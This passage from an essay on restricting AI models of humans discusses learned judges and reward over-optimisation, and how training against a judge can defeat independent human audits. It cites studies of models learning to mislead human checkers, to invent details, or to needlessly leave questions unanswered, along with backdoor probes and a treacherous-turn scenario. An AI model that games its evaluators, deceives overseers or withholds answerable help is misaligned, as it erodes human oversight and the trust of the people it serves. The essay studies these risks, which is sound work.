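| Filter that predicts the reviewers perfectly | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Reward, with no more good designs | 50 | 45 | 30 | 60% |
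| Reward, with more good designs | 70 | 63 | 18 | 78% |

A perfect filter discards exactly the designs that the reviewers would have rejected. The reviewers then pass every design they see, so their review adds nothing, and a passed design is as likely to be good as it was without the filter. The builders may believe they have two checks. With two independent checks of this quality, a passed design would be good about 99 per cent of the time, but with the judge and the reviewers together the figure is still only 90 per cent.

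When the judge's score is the generator's reward, the generator can learn to make more of the bad designs that pass. It may also make more good designs, which partly compensates. If 60 per cent of bad designs pass, good designs would have to rise from 50 to about 86 per cent of the generator's output for 90 per cent of passing designs to still be good.

These dangers arise even if the judge models humans only in the sense of predicting their judgments. It doesn't need to represent any reviewer, because a fixed preference does the same damage if the reviewers share it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem to studying from past exam papers, which raises your mark more than your knowledge. A valuation record is much like a set of marked past papers. Tong and colleagues trained an idea generator against a citation judge, and the models that graded it also predicted citations, so the test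 was of the same kind as the training.

### Why training against a judge makes this worse

In the earlier model, a judge's score is quality plus rater habits. If the two vary independently between designs, each on a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of 10 designs will on average be about 1.1 points above the mean in both quality and habit. The highest-scoring of 10,000 will on average be about 2.7 points above the mean in both. A longer search therefore finds better designs, but the judge also overrates them by more. If quality has a ceiling, as when a bracket can't be made any lighter without breaking, any rise in the score beyond that point has to come from habit.

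An imperfect judge doesn't always cause trouble. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The judge's errors cause trouble when they favour something the generator can find and produce. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the judge's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving.

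Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured the gap between a learned judge's scores and actual quality in small language models that answer ordinary requests. They built one judge on a Qwen model and one on a Llama model, and matched them so that each predicted about 80 per cent of new verdicts correctly. They used two larger reward models as the standard of quality. Over 600 rounds of training, the judges' scores rose steadily while quality levelled off, and between 41 and 66 per cent of the final rise in score had no matching rise in quality.

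What the generators learned depended on the judge. The Qwen judge gave higher scores to confident, specific answers. When asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, generators trained against it invented details 97 to 100 per cent of the time, up from 83 and 95 per cent before training. The Llama judge gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent. Generators trained against it left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The two judges had the same accuracy, so nobody could have told from the accuracy figures which judge would produce which of these opposite faults.

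Both judges also failed to mark down answers that agreed with a user's mistake. Yet the generators didn't become more agreeable, because neither judge gave extra credit for agreeing. By the same reasoning, a citation judge that didn't mark down weak experiments would do less harm than one that gave extra points for fashionable topics.

Quality can also fall during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a weaker language model to check each answer against a list of criteria. A stronger model graded the same answers but was not used in training. On the science questions, the stronger model's score for the largest model they trained fell 21.5 points from its peak, while the weaker model's score kept rising. In legal reasoning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that training lowered a model's accuracy by 43 points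 on a test of 320 questions. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4, while its answers gained citations and legal jargon.

In these experiments, the mistakes were the judges' own. Wang and colleagues' judges learned from verdicts from the larger reward models, so a careful person might well have noticed the invented towns. Builders can reduce such mistakes by retraining the judge on new human feedback, although *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that each round helps less than the one before. But new verdicts from the same reviewers can't correct the reviewers' own habits. Another survey, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), finds that judges trained to imitate reviewers' scores often fit the reviewers' biases too closely.

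### When the people checking are fooled too

The closest real match to the worked example is an older experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes how they trained small language models with rewards based on human judgment, then asked people to check the models' answers. On questions about a long passage, the checkers had three minutes each. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent when one judge supplied the rewards and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with another. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

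A design panel with a week and a test rig would catch more errors than people given only three minutes. The models were also weak by current standards. A stronger generator would produce more correct answers, but its wrong answers might be harder to catch.

Wen and colleagues ran a second test, on programming, with no learned judge in the reward. They had noticed that people check a program by trying a few easy inputs, so they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the problem's two easiest tests. People given ten minutes per program then misjudged 45.7 per cent of them, compared with 31.3 per cent before training. A rule that runs two tests contains no model of a person, yet it had the checkers' blind spot because Wen and colleagues had copied their method. An audit can therefore lose its independence even if inspectors would find no human model inside the AI.

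*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modelling reviewers' false beliefs to try to correct for their mistakes. This would give the AI a much more explicit model of humans than the judge being corrected provides.

Keeping human models out doesn't fully protect the audit either. If reviewers reject a design and the builders adjust the system until its designs pass, the builders are themselves selecting for designs that get past the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it weaker because it happens less often. For comparison, a judge scored about 307,000 answers in each of Wang and colleagues' training runs, while a team might hold a few dozen audits a year.

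Shah agreed that fewer independent audits would make AI riskier, but thought this mattered far less than designing the system well. He may be right about AI in general, but when the builders of a domain-restricted AI can't confirm that the design worked, checking the output is one of the main ways to find out. The worry about audits is weaker where the output can be checked without relying on opinion, as when a proof checker tests a theorem or a test rig loads a bracket until it breaks. It is strongest for importance, elegance and ease of use.

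### The task and the source of the feedback

Shah's main claim in the 2021 conversation was that how much an AI models humans depends more on its task than on the source of its feedback. An AI learns about people from working on marketing but mostly not from designing transistors, regardless of who grades its work.

In an earlier exchange, he asked Garrabrant to imagine replacing an automatic source of feedback with a person who gives exactly the same feedback. Garrabrant accepted that the system would be the same in practice, unless it could work out that it was dealing with a person. For instance, if an engineer and a strain gauge rank a thousand brake levers identically, training on either ranking produces the same judge. So knowing that a judge learned from people tells us little unless their verdicts differ from what an instrument would have reported.

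Garrabrant answered that real feedback from people is rarely so clean. An AI that has to predict people in many different situations learns much of what it would need to manipulate them, even if nobody rewards manipulation. He agreed, though, that an AI is more likely to start manipulating people when its task is about them.

Shah's claim is a good reply to the worry about manipulation, but it doesn't help with audits. A judge can inherit reviewers' blind spots about transistors without learning anything about psychology, and the generator it steers will still produce bad transistors that the same reviewers approve. It therefore matters a great deal for an audit whether the judge and the auditors come from the same community.

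### Feedback on results and on reasoning

The two did agree that feedback on an AI's reasoning carries more information about people than feedback on its results. People commenting on the reasoning have to draw on their own sense of how to think, and Garrabrant suspected that their feedback would therefore convey much of what is distinctively human, even on a physics problem.

Strictly speaking, valuation records contain only feedback on results, because the raters wrote them about other people's finished work and never watched the AI. But some records also preserve the raters' reasoning, and those are closer to feedback on process. A rough ordering, from least reasoning to most, would be:

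| Valuation record | What it preserves |
|---|---|
| Citation counts, library membership, patent grants, design scores | The verdict alone |
| Library reviewers' comments | Requests for changes, such as a more general lemma |
| Written design reviews | Objections, with reasons and imagined users |
| Patent examiners' letters | A legal argument for each rejection |
| Examiners' letters with applicants' replies | Two people trying to change each other's minds |

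The ordering ranks records only by how much of the raters' reasoning they show. A patent grant alone contains no reasoning, but the examiner had to consider what a skilled person would find obvious, so the task itself involves people, much as Shah argued. Citation counts also contain no reasoning, but fame and fashion affect them.

An AI trained only on bare verdicts has to discover for itself how to reason, and its reasoning may be very unlike human thought and hard to understand. Garrabrant saw this as a different kind of risk from the one human models bring, and wasn't sure which was larger. He wanted researchers to work on both.

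### Telling thoughts about physics from thoughts about people

By 2021, Garrabrant's main reason for the restriction was a worry about inspection that does not appear in *Thoughts on Human Models*. He still described human modelling as close to manipulation, but he meant that an overseer would find it hard to tell them apart, however likely one was to turn into the other. Honest explanation shades into slick persuasion, but thinking about transistors doesn't shade into either, so an overseer might be able to recognise it even in a system much more capable than people. The boundary can exclude some good behaviour, as long as it excludes the bad and leaves enough useful work inside.

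Wen and colleagues found some support for his pessimism. They tried a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, this method had almost perfectly detected models that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a hidden cue. It did no better than chance on models that had come to mislead people through ordinary training. However, the programming model may never have represented the people checking its work, in which case the probe had no such representation to find.

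Shah was more optimistic. He expected overseers to have several tools, such as searching for situations in which the AI misbehaves, examining the concepts it has learned, and asking what it would have done in other circumstances. He also had some hope that AI would usually learn what its trainers intend.

Garrabrant's argument supports restricting human models in the rater sense, which would still allow a judge with fixed tastes. That restriction would serve Garrabrant's purpose, but it would not protect the audit, because such a judge can share the reviewers' blind spots.

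### Learning about people later

Shah's other objection was that a system confined to science would be far more frightening if it became much more capable. While it was only somewhat smarter than people, he thought it would be less risky than the alternatives, because it wouldn't understand its overseers and so couldn't carry out a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to betray them. A much more capable system, if it had goals, would probably seek resources, and so would have a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about people very quickly, without anyone having trained it to care what they want.

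Garrabrant replied that he wouldn't want to rely on such systems forever. He imagined using one for a limited period to develop technology that would make a safer approach possible, but he admitted he had no realistic plan for this.

If Shah is right, leaving a judge out of the system gives only temporary protection against manipulation. An AI that could work out human psychology for itself would gain little from a few million citation verdicts. But the audit is at risk starting in the first round of training, when the generator may know nothing about people except which designs score well.

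## Ways to obtain judgments of usefulness under the restriction

A generator can learn what pleases reviewers only if their judgments reach it somehow, so builders can try to control the route. They have at least five options:

- People choose among finished outputs, and the AI never learns what they chose.
- A separate judge ranks the outputs, but its scores never train the generator.
- Measurements replace human verdicts.
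- The judge learns from verdicts after the builders have removed traces of the raters.
- The AI may model people, but only up to a stated level of detail.

Builders can also mix these, for example by measuring a bracket's strength and leaving its looks to people.

### How much a choice can convey

A choice among N options conveys at most log₂ N bits, so someone who picks one of 1,024 outputs conveys at most 10 bits. Training labels can convey far more. Tong and colleagues trained their citation judge on 720,341 pairs of papers with one binary label each, so the labels conveyed at most 720,341 bits. This is about 90 kilobytes, the size of a plain text of some 15,000 words.

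The real figure is probably lower. A label that the judge could already have predicted with 80 per cent confidence conveys only about 0.72 bits on average, and much of the information in the labels is about the papers rather than the people who cited them.

The same counting works for other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Most bits it can pass on | What receives them |
|---|---|---|
| People pick one of 1,024 outputs | 10 | The chosen output |
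| A judge picks one of about a billion outputs | 30 | The chosen output |
| A judge picks the best of 8 continuations at each of 50 steps | 150 | The finished output |
| Builders retrain the generator on 1,000 outputs that a judge picked from a million | About 11,400 | The generator |
| A judge compares 8 proposals for each of 4,000 papers, as a reward | 112,000 | The generator |
| Citation labels for 720,341 pairs | 720,341 | The judge |

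The row on rewards covers one pass through the papers that Tong and colleagues used to train their idea generator, with 28 comparisons per paper.

These limits apply only to the information that the choices and labels add, not to information about people already in a pretrained model or to the contents of the judged texts. If a title and abstract together are about 1,000 characters long, the texts in the citation pairs total roughly 1.4 gigabytes, counting repeats, or 16,000 times the size of the labels.

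A few bits can also have a large effect. A pretrained model may already know which laboratories are famous, and one bit would then be enough to determine whether it favours them. The bit count is most informative when the system starts out knowing nothing about people.

### People choose among finished outputs

In the simplest arrangement, the generator produces a batch of outputs, a proof checker or simulator discards the invalid ones, and people pick what they want from the rest. The builders then keep those choices out of everything the AI later sees.

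*Thoughts on Human Models* describes the loss of an independent audit as a rise in the mutual information between an AI's outputs and the human judgment that checks them. Choosing among finished outputs raises this mutual information very little. People may still choose a plan that only looks good, but only if the batch contains one. If a generator that knows nothing about its reviewers produces a seriously misleading plan once in a billion outputs, about one in a million batches of 1,024 will contain such a plan. In general, choosing one of 2ᵏ outputs, which takes k bits, can make any kind of output at most 2ᵏ times as common.

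The same arithmetic limits the benefit. If one theorem in a million is worth having, only about one in a thousand batches of 1,024 outputs contains one. At ten minutes per output, reading a batch takes 171 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work.

Builders are far more likely to get something useful from a generator if they give it a list of open problems than if they let it search all of mathematics. But the problem statements also carry information from the people who wrote them. A page of text can easily hold several thousand bits, most of which will concern the problem, though some will reflect what its author finds interesting.

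The arrangement fails if people's choices end up in the generator's training data. This could happen by accident if people add the theorems they liked to a shared library and the builders later train a new version of the generator on that library. The people who chose an output also can't provide an independent check of it, since whatever misled them the first time will probably mislead them again.

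### A judge kept apart from the generator

An automated judge can score far more material than people can. Builders can use it purely as a filter, without ever training the generator on its scores.

The judge is still a human model in the prediction sense, and if it is built on a language model, it contains far more information about people than it could have learned from citation labels. This option therefore satisfies the restriction only if the restriction applies to the generator alone. That seems a reasonable reading when the judge only ranks, because the one system that invents things then contains little information about people.

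But an automated judge can also select much more strongly than people do, because it can compare far more outputs. A misleading plan that the generator produces once in a billion outputs will more likely than not appear among a billion of them, and a judge that misses the same flaws as the reviewers may well rank it first. Selection is even stronger if the judge guides the search step by step. Picking the best of eight continuations fifty times amounts to choosing among about 10⁴⁵ possible outputs, even though no score has ever changed the generator's parameters. So besides keeping the scores out of training, the builders would need to limit how many outputs the judge chooses from, and probably avoid using it to guide the search.

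Training the next generator on the judge's favourites is an easier mistake to make, because a team may think of it as using good data. The selection can carry thousands of bits about what the judge likes.

An untrained generator produces worse proposals than one trained against the judge. Tong and colleagues compared their larger idea generator with three strong general models, and its average win rate rose from 30.3 to 54.2 per cent after this training. Since the evaluators were language models predicting citations, the real gain may be smaller. Having the judge pick the best of eight proposals from the original generator would show how much of the gain depends on training. If that did nearly as well, builders would lose little by using the judge only as a filter.

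A filter that copies the reviewers adds no independent check, as the earlier example of design reviews showed. Builders can reduce this problem by training the judge on one community's verdicts and having a different community do the audit. They can also send the auditors some outputs that the judge has never ranked, to see how good the generator is without it.

### Measurements in place of verdicts

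When a useful property can be measured, the builders can use measurements instead of opinions. They can load a bracket until it breaks, run a battery until it fades, or count how many more problems an automatic prover solves in a minute when it is allowed to use a new lemma. They can use these results as rewards, because a generator that learns from them learns about brackets, batteries and proofs.

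Garrabrant imagined something like this in his 2021 conversation with Shah. An AI might learn mathematics by a process resembling self-play, much as a program learns Go, and discover for itself how useful a concept such as a limit is. Hobson suggested choosing problems that unlimited computing power could solve by brute force, such as differential equations, since anyone can specify those exactly. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that technical results from research on human feedback might carry over if the feedback came from a purely algorithmic source instead of people. It also predicts that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

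Some human information remains because people choose what to measure and what limits a design must meet. Ten limits, each given to three figures, carry about 100 bits, but an engineer can read all ten and see that none describes a reviewer. Compression measures are similar, though they contain some information from whoever chose the theorems in the library.

The main drawback of measurements is that they don't cover everything people can judge, such as whether a theorem is important or a lever looks cheap. They are also slow. A test rig that compares 20 pairs of levers a day would need almost a century to produce as many labels as the citation judge had. It wouldn't need that many, because each measurement shows how much stronger one lever is and doesn't depend on what is fashionable. But developers of batteries or medicines may wait years for a few hundred results.

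Shah was doubtful for a different reason. He thought AI could certainly do some science without learning from people, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But he would have bet against training good scientific reasoning in general without human feedback, because the AI would need something like evolution to discover how to reason, when it could have learned this from people. He considered plans that use human feedback more than a hundred times as likely to work. Kumar and Garrabrant concede part of this point. Builders may want to copy some human ways of thinking to improve performance, and these may contain a lot of information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

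A generator will exploit whatever a measure omits, as when an optimiser shrinks a bicycle frame towards nothing. But these failures have one advantage over those of a learned judge, because nothing has shaped them to get past a reviewer. Anyone can see that a frame is too small to ride. A hidden crack that grows over ten years is harder to notice, but at least the generator was not rewarded for hiding it from reviewers.

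### Removing traces of the raters

Builders who need judgments of usefulness can try to remove information about people from them, starting by deleting names, institutions and dates from everything the judge reads. Tong and colleagues left out the authors' names, their institutions and the journal, but their judge's printed reasoning shows that such deletions guarantee little.

In one pair of physics papers from November 2010, the judge correctly chose the paper on a new method for recognising fast-moving particles in collider data. It explained that the method "has become a standard tool", which the base model must have learned from text written after the abstract. In the pair that included OpenAI's music generator, the judge mentioned the project's website, whose address contains the company's name. It may have found the address in the abstract, which would mean that removing the author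 list left a clue behind, or it may have remembered the address, in which case editing the abstract would not have helped.

The cleaning therefore has to begin with pretraining. Recent experiments show that this can work well for a clearly defined topic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of keywords to find suspect documents. Their stricter filter discarded every document with at least two keywords, which removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a less strict version, a small classifier checked suspect documents in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

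The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They still did poorly on the missing biology after the researchers trained them on it for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, have usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, with less damage to other abilities. It slowed their largest models' learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power, and the effect grew with model size. Filtering tokens would suit a domain-restricted AI because builders could delete a sentence's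 reference to a famous laboratory and keep the physics.

There are three reasons to expect less success with people than with medicine or dangerous biology. One is that information about people isn't confined to one topic. A keyword such as "pathogen" picks out a small part of the internet, but almost every text has an author who is explaining, arguing or trying to impress someone.

A filtered model can also still use what it reads. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question about dangerous biology, the models did well despite never having learned the subject. A judge always reads the papers it judges, so if an abstract reveals that a famous company wrote it, the judge can use that fact even if its pretraining contained nothing about the company. Adding a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of the topic did stop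 the biology models from using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood both the passages and further training.

The remaining difficulty is that an AI can infer some missing facts from others. A drug's name is arbitrary, so a model that has never read it is unlikely to guess it. Facts about people are less arbitrary, and as Christiano pointed out, the things people make reveal information about how they think. A library of theorems reveals such information even with every name removed.

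### Erasing what the judge has learned

Builders can also let the judge read ordinary text and afterwards remove particular facts from its internal representation. Researchers call this concept erasure. Inside the judge, each paper becomes a list of numbers, h. Suppose the papers from famous and unknown institutions differ along one direction, w, where w is a list of the same length as h, scaled to have length 1. A simple method removes that direction from every paper:

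h′ = h − (w · h)w

After this step, the direction w alone no longer distinguishes the two groups, but combinations of numbers may still do so. Suppose each paper has two numbers, and papers from famous institutions have (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often, while the others have (1, −1) or (−1, 1) equally often. Both groups average (0, 0), so a method that removes differences between the averages has nothing to remove. But the product of the two numbers still identifies each paper's group, since it is 1 for the famous institutions and −1 for the others.

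This weakness is common in practice. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), several leading methods guard only against linear adversaries, which use weighted sums, and nonlinear ones can still recover the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) says the general problem "remains largely an open problem". *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* proposes using one network to compress each item into a code that is statistically independent of the unwanted attribute, and another to rebuild the original from the code and the attribute together. If the independence holds, no adversary can recover the attribute from the code. However, builders have to check the independence on a limited sample, so the guarantee depends on how reliable that check is.

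Erasure also reduces accuracy. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove an attribute gradually and measure how much usefulness is lost. Their method preserved more usefulness than earlier methods and worked better on representations from more capable models, which separate attributes more cleanly. Erasure may therefore reduce accuracy less as judges improve.

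However, when the attribute and quality are correlated, even better methods can't avoid losing some information about quality. Suppose again that famous mathematicians prove better theorems by one point on average, and raters add two more points for fame. If the judge's scores are fully independent of fame, both groups must have the same average score, so the erasure removes the one point of real quality along with the two points for fame. Keeping that one point would require knowing how to divide the three, and we can't work that out from the verdicts alone.

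### Training against an adversary

Erasure can take place during training as well, with the help of an adversary that searches the judge's internal activity for facts about the raters or authors. The builders train the judge to minimise

L = (error in predicting verdicts) − λ × (the adversary's error)

The number λ sets how much accuracy the builders will give up to make the adversary fail.

As with facts about humanity in general, the test works only if the adversary hasn't already learned the fact it is meant to find in the judge. This is easy to arrange for facts that vary between papers, such as institutions. Builders can train the adversary on some papers and test it on others whose origin it hasn't seen. But if every rater in the record prefers short proofs, that fact is the same for every theorem, and an adversary that has learned it will always answer correctly, whatever the judge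 contains. Adversaries can therefore help remove a judge's information about particular authors and raters, but they can't test for tastes that all the raters share, and those tastes are enough to spoil an audit.

Christiano's objection to hiding information applies whichever method is used. He asked whether hiding facts about people would stop an AI from answering questions by predicting what a person would say instead of answering honestly. His strongest background worry was that safety would then depend on keeping a fixed set of facts hidden from an increasingly sophisticated system. He compared this to "security through obscurity", which means protecting a computer system by keeping its design secret. If an AI worked out the hidden facts about people, nobody could change them the way an engineer can replace a stolen password.

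He also thought that training itself can reveal what the builders are trying to hide. An AI trained to answer people's questions gets enough information from that training to infer how people see the world. The same applies to a judge, which has to learn from raters' verdicts. Those verdicts reflect the raters' habits, however thoroughly the builders clean the papers.

The filtering results are some evidence against the broader worry. Filtering out medicine became more effective as the models grew, and it was hard to teach dangerous biology to models trained without it. But these subjects were full of facts that a model can't easily infer, and none of the models was trying to find out what had been removed. Christiano allowed that a moderate leak might be harmless. He still preferred methods that would work even if the AI had a good model of people, and would return to hiding information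 only if the alternatives failed.

### Allowing coarse models of people

If some modelling of people is unavoidable, the builders could permit it up to a limit, as in Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie". The name refers to the school of psychologists who described what people do without discussing their mental states. A citation judge fits that description fairly well, since it maps a paper to a response.

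According to Arbital, such a design might need an allowed class of human models that is clearly safe, meaning that nothing in the class could be sapient. It might also need a reliable way to detect every time the AI tries to model a human, including when it models something else that humans have partly affected. The entry adds that the limits must be "reflectively stable", meaning that an AI able to change itself would keep them.

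A small citation judge could meet the requirement about sapience. A formula with 15 weights for each of 50 fields would contain 750 numbers, or about 1.5 kilobytes at 16 bits each, and inspectors could read all of them. Each field's weights could reflect what its community cites, so the formula might be a human model in the rater sense, but an extremely coarse one. Its level of detail would be easy to state, whereas nobody knows how to measure the detail of the models of people in a 30-billion-parameter judge trained on much of the internet.

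The requirement about detection is much harder to meet. People wrote every paper that a citation judge reads, and chose its topic, examples and wording. A detector that flags anything partly affected by people would therefore flag every input, along with steel prices, crop yields and atmospheric carbon dioxide levels. Flagging everything does no harm if the whole judge belongs to the allowed class, as the small formula does. For a judge built on a language model, the detector would have to distinguish using a permitted summary of a field's tastes from reconstructing how a reader thinks. Present inspection methods can't reliably make that distinction.

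So a small enough citation judge could probably pass, but it might not be very useful. Gangloff's formula did well on formal theorems, where a computer can identify every dependency. On ordinary papers, features of a theorem's statement predicted mathematicians' choices only slightly better than guessing.

Arbital also mentions a possible exception that would let the AI model some of its programmers' intentions in more detail, though still not well enough to manipulate them. A judge trained on the builders' verdicts might fall under this exception. It would learn what they want more directly than a citation judge could. But if the same builders then audited the output, the AI would have a model of its auditors.

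People could also approve each subject before the AI may model it. According to the entry, this would require sustained vigilance, especially if the AI proposed a new human-modelling subject every second. At that rate it would make 86,400 proposals a day, and checking each for ten minutes would take 1,800 people working eight-hour shifts.

Christiano commented on the entry that he would be shocked to see people accept so large a loss of usefulness. He thought it would take an exceptionally well-coordinated group or world, and the failure of every reasonable approach to controlling AI. His doubt seems right for systems whose value depends on broad knowledge of people, and for companies whose competitors accept no such limits. It applies less where a narrow system is already the best tool. For example, DeepMind could build AlphaFold without an understanding of people and lose no usefulness,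 because predicting a protein's shape doesn't require one.
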